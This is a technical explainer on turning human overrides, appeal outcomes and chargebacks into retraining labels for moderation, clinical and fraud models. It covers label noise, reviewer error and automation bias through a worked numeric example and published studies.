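# Using overrides and appeal outcomes as retraining labels for deployed models

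## What overrides, appeals and disputes record about a deployed model

Many organisations let a machine-learning model make or suggest decisions and let people contest the results. A doctor can decline a drug that a clinical system recommends, the author of a removed post can ask the platform to review the removal, and a cardholder can tell her bank that she didn't make a payment. The organisations record these challenges, and some use the records to train the next version of the model, reasoning that it should learn from the disagreement of people who knew the case. Whether it learns the right thing depends on who disagreed and on what happened in the many cases that nobody contested.

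An override happens when a person rejects or changes a model's output before or while acting on it. An appeal outcome is a reviewer's decision to uphold or overturn the original decision after the affected person asks for a second review. A dispute resolution settles a claim between parties, such as a card chargeback (the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the merchant) or an insurance denial that a patient takes to an outside reviewer. Cases that someone overrode, appealed or disputed are contested, and all others are uncontested.

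### How developers retrain a deployed model

The models in question are mostly classifiers, which sort inputs into categories (fraud or not, against the rules or not), and recommenders, which propose an action or an item. Developers train both on examples that pair an input with a label, the answer the model is trained to give. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. It does not check whether the labels are correct, so a wrong label influences the model as strongly as a right one.

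A classifier usually produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. An operator can move the threshold without retraining the model. For example, the payment company Stripe's documentation, *Transaction risk prevention*, describes how its fraud tool Radar gives payments a risk score from 0 to 99. By default, a score of 65 or more means elevated risk, and a score of 75 or more means high risk and causes Radar to block the payment. Meta also separates prediction from action. According to its *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a different system decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a person.

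Two numbers describe how good the resulting decisions are:

- precision = correctly flagged cases ÷ all flagged cases
- recall = correctly flagged cases ÷ all cases that deserved a flag

A lower threshold catches more of the bad cases, so recall rises, but it usually flags more innocent ones too, so precision falls. Operators choose how to balance the two. Roblox (2025), the gaming platform, writes that it trains its moderation systems to err on the side of removing anything that might break a rule, and then works to reduce false removals. A platform with that policy expects some wrong removals and needs a way to find them.

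A content moderation model needs repeated retraining because users invent slang and new ways round the filters, and because the rules change. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) points out that a traditional classifier learns a fixed set of harm categories, so a change of policy requires fresh labelled data and another expensive round of training.

In a typical retraining cycle, the operator logs each input, the model's score and the action that followed. Someone then labels part of the log. The team sets aside some of the labelled cases for testing, trains a new model on the rest (often mixed with older data), picks a threshold, and replaces the old model if the new one does better on the test cases. Labelling is the hard step because the true answer often arrives late or never.

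In medicine it arrives late. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, write about software that recommends treatments for chronic illness, and the outcomes they have in mind are blood pressure at 30 days, a marker of heart strain at 60 days, or a hospital admission within 90. In payments it arrives late for the transactions that go through and not at all for the ones that the model blocks, since a payment that never happened cannot turn out to be fraudulent. (For a small subset of payments Stripe alters the reported risk score, partly in order to obtain data for developing later models.)

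In content moderation, no later event reveals whether a post broke the rules, so the only way to check a decision is to judge the post again. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta authors, therefore defines a wrong removal as one that is inconsistent with the platform's own policy, given the same evidence and the same bar for removal. It lists the number of such removals as "unobservable". A platform could pay experts to re-judge everything, but that isn't feasible at the scale of a large platform.

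Contested cases seem useful for retraining because each comes with a human judgement the organisation has already paid for, and they cluster where the model is most likely to have gone wrong. According to *User Appeals*, from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, a body for people who do moderation work, people who appeal usually believe in good faith that they broke no rule, while blatant offenders seldom appeal. Appeals therefore lean heavily towards decisions that users think are mistakes. This is also a reason to be wary of them, because people choose whether to appeal, and those who don't may have been treated no better.

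A deployed model's outputs influence the data from which developers train its successor, which engineers call a feedback loop. The same loop can keep a system current and reinforce its errors. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* describes a "human-technology feedback loop", in which reviewers train the system with every decision, as vital to keeping the system current. *The Self-Fulfilling Algorithm*, an essay by the medical librarian O'Hanlon (2026), draws on a 2025 article by Hasanzadeh and colleagues to describe a harmful loop, in which clinicians go along with inaccurate recommendations, the hospital stores what they did as the correct answer, and the next round of training reinforces the error.

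### From the model's output to a row of training data

Singh and colleagues, at the company Altitude, say that a record of a clinician's response should hold the patient's state, the system's recommendation, the response (accept, modify or reject), the clinician's action and identity, the payment contract in force, and the patient's outcome at a later follow-up. In their example, the system recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of hospital admission, for a 67-year-old with heart failure, and the clinician refers the patient to a cardiologist instead.

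The resulting training row has the patient's state as its input and a preference for the referral over the drug as its label. The outcome field stays empty for weeks or months, so a team that retrains before it is filled will be training on the clinician's opinion alone. That opinion may not even be about the drug. One of the clinicians in the example agrees with the guideline and refers the patient only because he has never started a patient on this drug by himself.

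Meta's *Appealed content* describes how the platform handles appeals of removed posts. After removing a post, the platform notifies its author, who can accept the decision or request another review. The post stays hidden during that review. If the reviewer agrees with the removal, the process ends. If not, another reviewer makes the final decision. A data engineer can then add the post to a dataset as an input, labeled "violates" if the removal was upheld or "does not violate" if it was overturned.

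The row should also include the policy that applied and its date. TSPA notes that platforms often judge an appeal under the rules in force when it arrives, which may differ from the rules at the time of the removal. If they do, the label and the model's decision are based on different rules. Meta uses both human review and technology to process appeals, so some of these "human" labels could have come from another model.

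Card disputes take the longest route to becoming training labels. Suppose Stripe's Radar gives a payment a score of 23, which counts as normal risk, and the charge goes through. Weeks later the real cardholder sees it on her statement and complains to her bank, which opens a dispute that the merchant can contest or accept. Or the merchant may notice the problem first, refund the customer and choose "Fraudulent" as the reason. Stripe says its models incorporate this feedback whenever a business marks a payment as fraudulent. The resulting training row pairs the label "fraud" with the data the model had at the moment of payment. It must exclude anything learned afterwards, because the next model won't have that information when it scores a payment.

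Marking a refund as fraudulent in Stripe also adds the customer's email address and the card's fingerprint to the merchant's default block lists. The correction therefore immediately changes which payments go through, before anyone retrains a model. This creates a small feedback loop, which is reasonable if the merchant is right about the fraud.

### Who says that they do this

Roblox makes the most direct public statement. Users can ask for an additional review, and if the reviewer overturns the decision, the example "becomes part of our dataset". Roblox says its other sources include user reports, cases where the model had been uncertain, examples written by language models, and a "golden set" that its policy experts pick by hand. It mentions only overturned decisions and doesn't say whether it also adds upheld ones. If it doesn't, the appeals would give the model examples of wrong removals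 but none of confirmed ones.

The larger platforms are vaguer. Meta wrote in November 2024 that it uses the information from every reviewer decision to train its technology. Read literally, that includes decisions by the second and third reviewers in an appeal, but Meta does not mention appeals there. Two other company statements suggest what form the labels take. *How technology helps prioritize review* describes reviewers marking which policy a post violates. In a 2021 reply to the Oversight Board, the outside body that rules on some of the company's moderation decisions, Facebook said that moderators answer a series of guiding questions, and that these answers help train the systems that predict violations. In its most recent account, *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, Meta promises that people will continue to train the models and that users can still appeal,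 but it does not link appeals to training.

YouTube similarly reports that human reviews supply most of its systems with millions of data points and that a person reviews each appeal, but it doesn't state that appeal decisions are among those data points. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing that state law requires, says that human moderation provides feedback for the company's machine-learning models and that moderators decide appeals. Some of these appeal decisions probably reach a training set, but this is an inference, and only Roblox says so outright.

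Among clinical vendors, Altitude's paper comes closest to a first-hand account. Singh and colleagues report that their framework came out of a live deployment, where early attempts to refine recommendations from clinician feedback went wrong. Some recommendations gradually disappeared because the clinicians overriding them lacked the skill to carry them out. This is a vendor's description of its own experience, and they have not yet published results from testing the framework. Overrides are plentiful, since the systematic review they cite found that clinicians override between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study.

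The companies making these statements do not publish how many contested cases enter training, how much weight those cases carry, or whether the reviewer could see the model's verdict before deciding. Chakrabarti and colleagues add that platforms rarely release the internal test sets they use to validate their systems, so outsiders can't check the effect either. *Case as Judge* (2026) is a partial exception. It describes a moderation system that decides new posts by comparing them with a library of past cases. Twenty senior moderators labelled the first cases over five rounds, with double-blind review of a random 10% in each round, and moderators later audit samples of the logged cases. That is far more than the big platforms disclose, but the cases come from ordinary moderation logs, not appeals.

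### A worked example

With so little public data, an invented platform is the best way to see how the numbers behave. Its model removes 100,000 posts, and 10,000 of those removals are wrong, in the sense that careful experts applying the platform's policy would have left the posts up. The model's precision is therefore 90%. (Its recall is unknown, because the example leaves out the posts that the model should have removed and didn't.)

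The authors belong to two groups. Group A has 40,000 removals, of which 4,000 are wrong, and group B has 60,000, of which 6,000 are wrong, so the model's removals are equally accurate for both groups. But the groups appeal at different rates. Authors in group A appeal 50% of wrong removals and 10% of correct ones, while authors in group B appeal 5% and 2%. Reviewers overturn 80% of the wrong removals they see and 10% of the correct ones.

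| Group | True status of the removal | Removals | Appeals | Overturned | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 |
| A | right | 36,000 | 3,600 | 360 | 3,240 |
| B | wrong | 6,000 | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| B | right | 54,000 | 1,080 | 108 | 972 |
| Both | | 100,000 | 6,980 | 2,308 | 4,672 |

A real platform doesn't have the column headed "True status of the removal", so it has only one row of totals for each group. Group A has 40,000 removals, 5,600 appeals and 1,960 overturned decisions, and group B has 60,000 removals, 1,380 appeals and 348 overturned decisions. Reviewers have overturned 4.9% of all removals in group A and about 0.6% in group B. An analyst with only those figures could easily conclude that the model makes about eight times as many mistakes per removal in group A, when the true error rate is 10% in both.

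Even these visible figures are simpler than real ones, because the example assumes that every appeal has arrived and concerns a removal among the 100,000. Agarwal and colleagues stress the need to track this correctly, because a reversal recorded this month may belong to a removal from an earlier month, and the Digital Services Act, the EU's platform law, gives users six months to complain.

They also show what the count of overturned removals is good for. Write R for the overturned removals, F for the unknown number of wrong removals, and ε for the share of R that reviewers should not have overturned. Then

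F ≥ (1 − ε) × R

whoever chooses to appeal, because each genuine reversal is one wrong removal and silence can only make the count smaller. In the example R is 2,308, and 468 of those reversals (360 + 108) are reviewers' mistakes, which makes ε about 20%. The formula gives F ≥ 1,840. That is true, and a long way below 10,000. Appeals can prove that a model makes at least so many mistakes, but they can't by themselves show how many it makes, and a platform would have to estimate ε separately, since that number is also invisible.

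Training requires more of the records than this, because every row needs its own correct label, and the labels can go wrong in three ways. Reviewers make mistakes, marking 468 rightful removals as errors and confirming 460 wrongful ones. Appeals cover wrongful removals selectively, with 7,700 of the 10,000 never appealed and 5,700 of those in group B. The model's own decisions also change the data, because people who lose posts may write differently or give up on appealing, so the next version trains on records that the current version helped produce.

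## Deciding what each record says about the model's answer

An override or an overturned removal shows that a person reached a different result from the model. It makes a good training label only if that person was answering the same question as the model. A doctor who overrides a drug recommendation because the pharmacy has run out hasn't judged the recommendation wrong, and a platform that restores a post to placate an advertiser hasn't decided that the post was within the rules. Both look like model errors in a log that stores only the result.

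For appeals, Agarwal and colleagues require the second reviewer to use the same evidence, context, policy version and standard of proof as the original decision. If new evidence arrives, they treat the outcome as a new decision and leave it out of their count of wrong removals. They use this rule to count errors, but a team that trains on appeals has even more reason to follow it. A classifier learns from every bad row it trains on, whereas an error count can be adjusted for a known share of bad entries, as they do with ε.

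### Why the clinician overrode the recommendation

Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five kinds by the cause of the disagreement. Four kinds call for a change, each to a different part of the system, and workflow overrides call for none.

| Kind | Cause | Example | What to update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows something about the patient that the system doesn't | The patient admits to skipping her medication, and the chart doesn't show it | The information about patients that the system takes as input |
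| Judgment | Both have the same information and the clinician disagrees | An experienced internist declines an SGLT2 inhibitor because the patient's potassium is 5.6 | The recommender itself |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools | There is no time for counselling in this visit, so it waits a week | Nothing: discard the record |
| Protocol | A rule of the institution takes precedence | The clinic requires a cardiologist to sign off | The information about the organisation that the system takes as input |
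| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to act | A nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on the drug refers her instead | A separate model of clinicians' skills |

Only a judgment override counts at full weight as evidence that the recommender ranked its options wrongly. A context override can be right for the patient and still make a bad training row. Suppose two patients have identical charts, but one has told her doctor that she stopped taking her tablets. The doctor overrides the recommendation for her and accepts it for the other patient. The recommender then trains on the same input with two opposite answers, which can only make it less certain about both patients. The remedy is to add a field for whether the patient takes her medicine. The override should stay out of the training data until someone can fill in that field.

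Protocol overrides need similar treatment. If the system takes the clinic's rules as an input, it can learn that this clinic requires a cardiologist to sign off first. Without that input, it may begin to recommend referrals at clinics that have no such rule.

Singh and colleagues give workflow overrides zero weight, because the clinician agreed with the recommendation but couldn't act on it. Managers may still want to count them, since a clinic where doctors often run out of time has a staffing problem. Capability overrides get reduced weight in the recommender and full weight in the model of clinicians' skills, so that difficult recommendations don't disappear, as some did in Altitude's early attempts.

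Clinicians don't write "capability" next to an override, so software has to infer the kind of override. Singh and colleagues propose a classifier that uses several clues, including what the clinician did instead. Choosing a different drug of the same class suggests context or judgment, whereas a completely different course, such as a referral, suggests protocol or capability. The classifier also uses the clinician's history. Someone who declines the same type of recommendation for every patient probably lacks the skill, while someone who declines it once probably has a reason to do with that patient. If 85% of the most capable clinicians accept a recommendation that one clinician rejects, capability becomes the more likely explanation. Where the software asks for a reason, the answer (such as "not comfortable initiating") is a direct but noisy label.

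These clues can mislead. Comparing clinicians with their colleagues can't distinguish one who lacks skill from one who is right when the others are wrong. Context and judgment overrides may look identical in the log, because the difference is something the clinician knew but didn't write down. Some clinicians may also click "patient preference" rather than admit that they don't feel competent.

For such reasons, Singh and colleagues want the classifier to output a probability for each kind. If it gives 60% to judgment and 40% to workflow, a team could count the override as 0.6 of an example. They also acknowledge a circularity, since the classifier relies on the outputs of the recommender and the skill model, and both train on its output. They would start the classifier from stated reasons and hand-labelled cases and update it less often than the other two, but they haven't established that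 the three models would converge, or that the result would be correct. Until Altitude reports its validation results, the five kinds are more useful as a checklist of causes than as categories that software can reliably assign.

### Accept, reject and modify

A model can learn more from an override if the clinician also chooses a replacement. Suppose a system can recommend any of ten treatments, and the clinician rejects its recommendation. The rejection alone doesn't show which of the other nine she would have chosen. If she picks another treatment, the record contains the answer she thinks is right.

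Singh and colleagues therefore want software to record what the clinician did instead along with the rejection, if necessary by linking the rejection to the clinician's next action on the same patient. That link is a guess, since the next order may concern a different problem. Asking the clinician directly would be more reliable, but only if it takes one or two clicks. They think even ten seconds of form-filling is intolerable for someone who handles dozens of recommendations an hour. At 36 recommendations an hour, the forms would take six minutes.

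In a yes-or-no classifier, rejecting the model's answer also corrects it, because ruling out "violates" leaves only "does not violate". When there are more than two possible answers, rejecting one doesn't show which of the others is right. If a platform sorts posts into four levels of risk and finds on appeal that "high" was wrong, it still doesn't know whether the label should be "safe", "low" or "medium". Similarly, a reviewer may decide that a post isn't hate speech without checking whether it breaks the rule on harassment.

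To train on a pair of alternatives, Singh and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. It gives every action a score R. The probability that a clinician prefers her own action a′ to the recommendation r is

P(a′ preferred to r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[R(a′) − R(r)]))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If a′ scores one point higher and β is 1, it is about 73%. Training raises R(a′) and lowers R(r) until the formula fits the choices clinicians made. The number β controls how closely a clinician's choices follow the scores, and Singh and colleagues set it higher for more capable clinicians.

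A modification gives the most information. If the system recommends 10 mg of a drug and the clinician orders 5 mg, the record shows the dose she prefers and that the recommendation was nearly right but too high.

Acceptance is often the weakest evidence of the three. Singh and colleagues treat it as a preference for the recommendation over whatever would have happened without it, which is fair when the clinician has first checked the patient's kidney function and potassium. But they also describe a clinician who accepts 95% of the system's recommendations without evaluating them, and whose acceptances therefore carry almost no information. A team that labels all acceptances "correct" is largely training the next model to repeat the current one's output.

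### Overturned removals that are not model errors

Like workflow and context overrides, some appeals change the result even though the model gave the right answer for the information it had. This is clearest when an appeal adds new evidence. Suppose a model removes a film clip for infringing copyright, and a reviewer restores it after the user appeals and attaches a licence. The user was entitled to post the clip, but the model could not have determined that from the clip itself. If the platform adds the clip to its dataset as "does not violate", the next model will learn to leave up similar clips from people who have no licence.

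A change of policy needs more care, because the same record can be useless for counting errors but good for training. Suppose a platform removes a post in March, relaxes the rule in April and restores the post on appeal in May. The model applied the March rule correctly, so the removal shouldn't be counted as an error. But the next model will enforce the April rule, so "does not violate" is the correct training label. Older rows are a risk because they are still labeled under the March rule.

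*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026; also titled *Case as Judge*) gives an idea of how many old labels a policy revision can make outdated. The researchers collected 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women from RedNote, the Chinese platform where they work, and recorded the correct risk level of each under two versions of the policy. The revision, which centred on detailed exemptions, changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The average precision of an ordinary fine-tuned model fell from 77.2% under the original policy to 65.1% under the revised one. The dataset covers a single contentious subject, so a fifth may be more than most revisions would change. But even when a revision changes far fewer labels, a team that doesn't store the policy version can't tell which records to judge again.

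Platforms also restore posts without anyone deciding that the removal was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues mention goodwill restores, actions on a whole account, bulk sweeps, mandatory restores, and restores made after the platform withdraws a faulty classifier. They warn that a platform may keep all of these in the same table as successful appeals and record no reasons. On the example platform, reviewers overturned 2,308 removals, 468 of them mistakenly. Suppose the platform also restored 300 rightly removed posts after an outage, as a gesture to authors who hadn't appealed, and logged them in the same table. The label "does not violate" would then be wrong for 768 of the table's 2,608 restored posts, or 29% instead of 20%.

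An operator can also lose by default. If the complainant wins automatically when the operator misses the deadline to respond, the outcome shows only that nobody defended the decision.

Finally, reviewers may apply a more lenient standard than the model. For example, the model might remove any post that is at least 70% likely to break a rule, while reviewers uphold a removal only if they are 95% sure. Reviewers would then restore a post at 80%, even though the model was right to remove it by its own standard. Training on such outcomes makes the next model more lenient without anyone deciding that it should be, mostly on the kinds of posts whose authors appeal.

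Ban appeals on Reddit show that people reviewing a decision may consider more than whether it was correct. For *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) interviewed volunteer moderators and then ran a four-month experiment in r/pics, which has over 29 million members. Moderators had made the original bans, so the study doesn't measure a model's mistakes. On appeal, the moderators asked banned users which rule they had broken, looked at how they behaved elsewhere on the site, and were more likely to lift a ban for someone who apologised. One moderator said it was enough if the user knew the guidelines and was willing to follow them. Someone who apologises is admitting the offence, so it would be wrong to label their comment "does not violate" because the apology got the ban lifted.

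The moderators granted 90 of the 880 appeals in the experiment. Some of those decisions may have corrected real mistakes, since moderators said that talking to a user sometimes made them realize they had missed the context or, as one put it, "simply did not get the joke". But the wording of the appeal also seems to matter a great deal. Atreja and colleagues used 6,543 earlier appeals to train a simple classifier to predict the moderators' decision from the words of the user's first message. It reached an F-score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.83, where 1 is perfect, without access to the comment that led to the ban. Part of that accuracy may come from users who described a genuine misunderstanding, but an outcome this predictable from the appeal is still doubtful evidence about the post.

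Refusals have a similar problem. Among the 438 users who went through Reddit's normal process, 175 received no reply from a moderator. The other 442 first had to fill in a form, and 311 of them never finished it, so no moderator saw their appeals. In all of these cases the ban remained in force. Marking them "upheld" in a log would treat the lack of a reply as a reviewer's agreement with the ban, so the label "violates" should require a reviewer's recorded decision.

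### What a chargeback proves

A fraud model predicts an event, whereas a moderation model applies a rule to a post. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk he gave as a Stripe manager, Manapat defined the target as whether a payment will "be charged back for fraud". The cardholder's complaint is a proper label even though the model never had that information, because it shows whether the predicted event took place. The requirement of equal evidence applies here only to the inputs, which must be limited to information available at the moment of payment.

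A fraud chargeback proves that the cardholder told her bank she hadn't made the payment and that the bank took the money back, but not that a thief used the card. A chargeback filed because an order never arrived is evidence against fraud, since the customer is confirming that she placed the order.

Some customers receive what they ordered and falsely deny the purchase, which the industry calls first-party misuse. In Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), merchants attributed 17% of fraudulent disputes to it, down from 20% a year earlier. Merchants in North America put the share at 21%. Visa's *MRC Vegas 2026* (2026), an account of an industry conference, reports that the survey covered more than 1,200 merchants in 37 countries. These figures are estimates by merchants, who lose money to the misuse, and they vary with who answers. Although 64% of all respondents reported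 an increase in such misuse, only 38% of the members of the Merchant Risk Council, an industry group, did so. If the 17% is roughly right, the cardholders themselves made about 170 of every 1,000 payments labelled "fraud".

Whether those 170 labels are wrong depends on what the model is for. Manapat's target is the chargeback, and the chargeback happened, so the labels are correct by that definition. That may be enough for a merchant who wants to avoid losses. But if the operator reads the score as the chance that a criminal is using the card, the labels are false, and the next model will treat ordinary purchases by real customers as signs of theft.

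Labels are also distorted when merchants don't contest disputes. Visa puts the average cost of resolving a first-party misuse dispute at $82, so a merchant loses money by fighting a false claim on a $40 order, even if he is certain to win. If he doesn't contest it, the log entry looks the same as an admission that the payment was fraudulent. Skill and resources also affect who wins. Merchant Risk Council members estimate that they win disputes at twice the rate of other merchants, and merchants in Latin America report lower win rates than those elsewhere. Two identical payments could therefore get opposite labels because one merchant keeps better records. A useful log includes whether the merchant contested the claim and what evidence he sent, such as the customer's order history or a matching device.

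Labels can also be wrong because some disputes have not arrived yet. According to Manapat, a cardholder may take a week, two weeks or two months to notice and dispute a payment. He describes training a model on 31 December with payments from January to September and testing it on those from October, which leaves out the last 60 days. Suppose criminals make 100 fraudulent payments in December, and cardholders have reported 30 of them by New Year's Eve. A team that trained on December's payments that night would label the other 70 as legitimate.

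The drawback of waiting is that the new model trains on nothing from November or December, and criminals change their methods. The wait is also only long enough for the dispute to arrive, so a team that wants to know whether the merchant contested the claim successfully has to wait longer, or store a provisional label and replace it later.

### Insurance appeals won on new documents

Insurance decisions involve the problems of both appeals and payments. Suppose an insurer's model recommends denying a scan because the file doesn't show that the patient tried physiotherapy first. She appeals, her doctor sends the physiotherapy notes, and an outside reviewer orders the insurer to pay. Agarwal and colleagues wrote their rule for posts, but it also applies here. The reviewer had new evidence and so made a new decision, and the model may have given the right answer for the original file.

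If the insurer labels the original file "approve", the next model will learn to approve scans when the notes are missing, including for patients who never had physiotherapy. The insurer can still get a good training row from the appeal by pairing the completed file with "approve". If the system can also request documents, the insurer can label the original file "ask for the physiotherapy notes", the answer that would have helped the patient. But when a reviewer overturns the denial on the unchanged file, that decision directly contradicts the model's answer, so the insurer should label the original file "approve".

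Frequent reversals based on new documents suggest a fault in the process, even though they don't show that the model misread anything. The insurer is letting the model decide before the file is complete, and retraining on the same incomplete files won't fix that. To distinguish these reversals from model errors, the insurer needs to know exactly what was in the file at each decision. An ordinary claims record that is overwritten whenever a document arrives won't show this.

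### What the log needs and how to label each record

Singh and colleagues warn that adding structured records to a finished system is much harder than designing them in from the start. A log that supports the distinctions above needs these fields:

- an identifier that ties each override, appeal or dispute to one original decision, so that two reviews of a removal don't become two labels
- the input exactly as the model received it, with the time, and any later evidence in a separate field
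- the model version, its score, the action it proposed and the action that followed
- the probability of letting the case through, if the operator allows some cases that the model would have blocked (Manapat logs this propensity for every payment)
- the policy version at the original decision and at the review, and the versions of any models involved in either
- the reviewer's or clinician's identity, whether she could see the model's answer, and what she chose instead
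- a reason from a short list, with a sentence of explanation where there is time (Lu and colleagues store a rationale with every past case so that auditors can check it)
- how the case ended, distinguishing a reviewed decision from a default, a bulk restore or an unanswered appeal
- the date of the label and of any later outcome, so that a late chargeback can replace a provisional "not fraud"

In the table, "full weight" means the weight before any correction for reviewer error.

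| Record | Label | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment override with an alternative | The clinician's action | Full weight |
| Judgment override without an alternative | "Not this action" | Lower weight |
| Context or protocol override | The clinician's action | Exclude until the missing fact or rule is an input |
| Workflow override | None | Exclude |
| Capability override | The clinician's action | Lower weight in the recommender, full weight in the skill model |
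| Acceptance by someone who accepts nearly everything | The recommendation | Much lower weight |
| Removal overturned on the same evidence, policy and standard | "Does not violate" | Full weight |
| Removal upheld by a reviewer who recorded a decision | "Violates" | Full weight |
| Appeal abandoned or unanswered | None | Exclude |
| Removal overturned on new evidence | None for the original input | Exclude, or add a row that includes the evidence |
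| Removal overturned because the policy changed | The answer under the new policy | Full weight if the next model will enforce that policy, but not a model error |
| Goodwill, bulk or default restore | None | Exclude |
| Removal overturned under a more lenient standard | "Does not violate" | Lower weight, or judge again by the original standard |
| Fraud chargeback that the merchant contested and lost | "Fraud" | Full weight |
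| Fraud chargeback that the merchant didn't contest | "Fraud" | Lower weight |
| Fraud claim defeated by evidence that the customer made the purchase | "Not fraud" | Full weight |
| Undisputed payment less than 60 days old | None yet | Wait |
| Insurance denial overturned on the same file | "Approve" | Full weight |
| Insurance denial overturned on new documents | "Approve" for the completed file only | Full weight for that row, and exclude the original file or label it "ask for the document" |

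## Measuring and correcting reviewers' mistakes

A record can show a real disagreement with the model and still carry the wrong answer, because the reviewer was mistaken. On the example platform, reviewers decide 928 of the 6,980 appeals wrongly (468 mistaken reversals and 460 mistaken confirmations), and those rows are unmarked in the log. The best evidence on how often real corrections are right comes from hospitals, where researchers reviewed patients' charts to judge whether doctors had good reason to dismiss a warning.

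### How often overrides are right

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of software that warns doctors about a drug as they prescribe it. In most of the studies that judged whether overrides were justified, a pharmacist or physician did so by comparing the chart with written criteria. The share of justified overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100% and varied nearly as much within a single type of alert.

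| Alert about | Alerts that doctors overrode | Overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| A drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63.4% to 100% |
| An interaction between drugs | 56.3% to 95.6% | 0% to 95% |
| The dose | 82% to 96.8% | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| A drug that is risky for older patients | 2.1% to 87.1% | 14.3% to 57% |
| The patient's kidney function | 74.4% to 97.1% | 27% to 87.5% |

The judges within each study agreed closely, which shows that they applied the same criteria, though those criteria could be wrong. The override rate is a poor guide to whether overrides are appropriate. In one intensive-care study in the review, doctors overrode 97.1% of the kidney alerts, and 87.5% of those overrides were appropriate. They overrode only 2.3% of the alerts for older patients, and 14.3% of those overrides were appropriate.

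Some of the spread comes from whose overrides the researchers sampled. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary-care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, found that 338 of 496 overrides of interaction alerts (68.2%) were appropriate. But all 496 came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, eight from each, so the figure may not hold for their colleagues. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* used a more careful sample of 300 overrides, 200 from frequent overriders and 100 from everyone else. The researchers did not tell the reviewers each prescriber's override rate, and a third reviewer settled disagreements. A team that copies this design has to weight the two groups by their real sizes before quoting an overall figure.

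A larger problem is that the share of correct overrides depends on the model as well as on the reviewers. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* covers 382 alerts for drugs whose alerts doctors often override, and only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. A doctor who dismissed all 382 without reading them would have been right 93% of the time.

The result reverses when the model is accurate. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 clinicians to diagnose 100 ear images, then to diagnose them again three months later with a model's diagnosis shown. The model alone was right on 95 of the 100. The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the model's in 499 of the 1,300 readings. At the second reading, they switched to the model's answer in 395 of these and rejected it in 104, and they were right in only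 33 of the 104. A team that trained on those rejections as corrections would have added about two wrong labels for every right one. The test was hard on the clinicians, who had only a still image and one minute to read it. It also excluded images on which two specialists had disagreed, so it lacked the unclear cases where a clinician might have had something to add.

The same effect appears in the running example. Reviewers are equally skilled with both groups, but wrong removals make up 36% of the appeals from group A (2,000 of 5,600) and 22% of those from group B (300 of 1,380). Mistakes therefore account for 18% of the posts reviewers restore in group A (360 of 1,960) and 31% in group B (108 of 348). Now suppose a better model cuts the share of wrong removals among appeals to 10%, while the reviewers' skill stays the same. Out of 1,000 appeals, they would rightly overturn 80 and wrongly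 overturn 90, so more than half of the "corrections" would be errors.

### Whether people find the model's mistakes

Overrides are most useful if people override the model more often when it is wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers test this on real decisions. In 2016 the county began showing its child-welfare call workers a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For the highest scores, the software also marked the investigation as "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. Faulty database queries made some scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the tool should have shown and compared the workers' decisions with both the correct and the displayed output.

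Workers investigated 66% of all cases the tool marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked by mistake. They also caught many scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Later events suggest they were right to do so. More than half of the investigated cases with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

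So the workers did tend to override the faulty scores, but they still followed most of the mistaken "mandatory" marks. The study also measures error against the score that a working tool would have produced, and that score can be wrong about a family too. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could look up the original records, which were correct, and had learned the job before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people hired later would do as well.

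### Labels made with the model's answer in view

Many acceptances are weak labels because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Several experiments have measured this bias.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found the largest effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The effect is probably near the largest a real product would cause, because few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in 30% of cases, and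 the first ten suggestions were chosen to win the radiologists' trust.

Reviewers would sometimes make the same mistake as a model even without seeing its output, because the same cases are difficult for people and software. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized study from 2026, shows how often this happened in one setting. Physicians who saw the software's suggestions gave the same wrong diagnosis as the software in 29 of the 51 consultations where it was wrong (57%). In the other arm, the software ran in the background without showing physicians its suggestions, and they made the same mistake as the software in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference could be due to chance (P = .09). Without the second arm, all 29 matches would have looked like automation bias, when about 20 of them might have occurred anyway.

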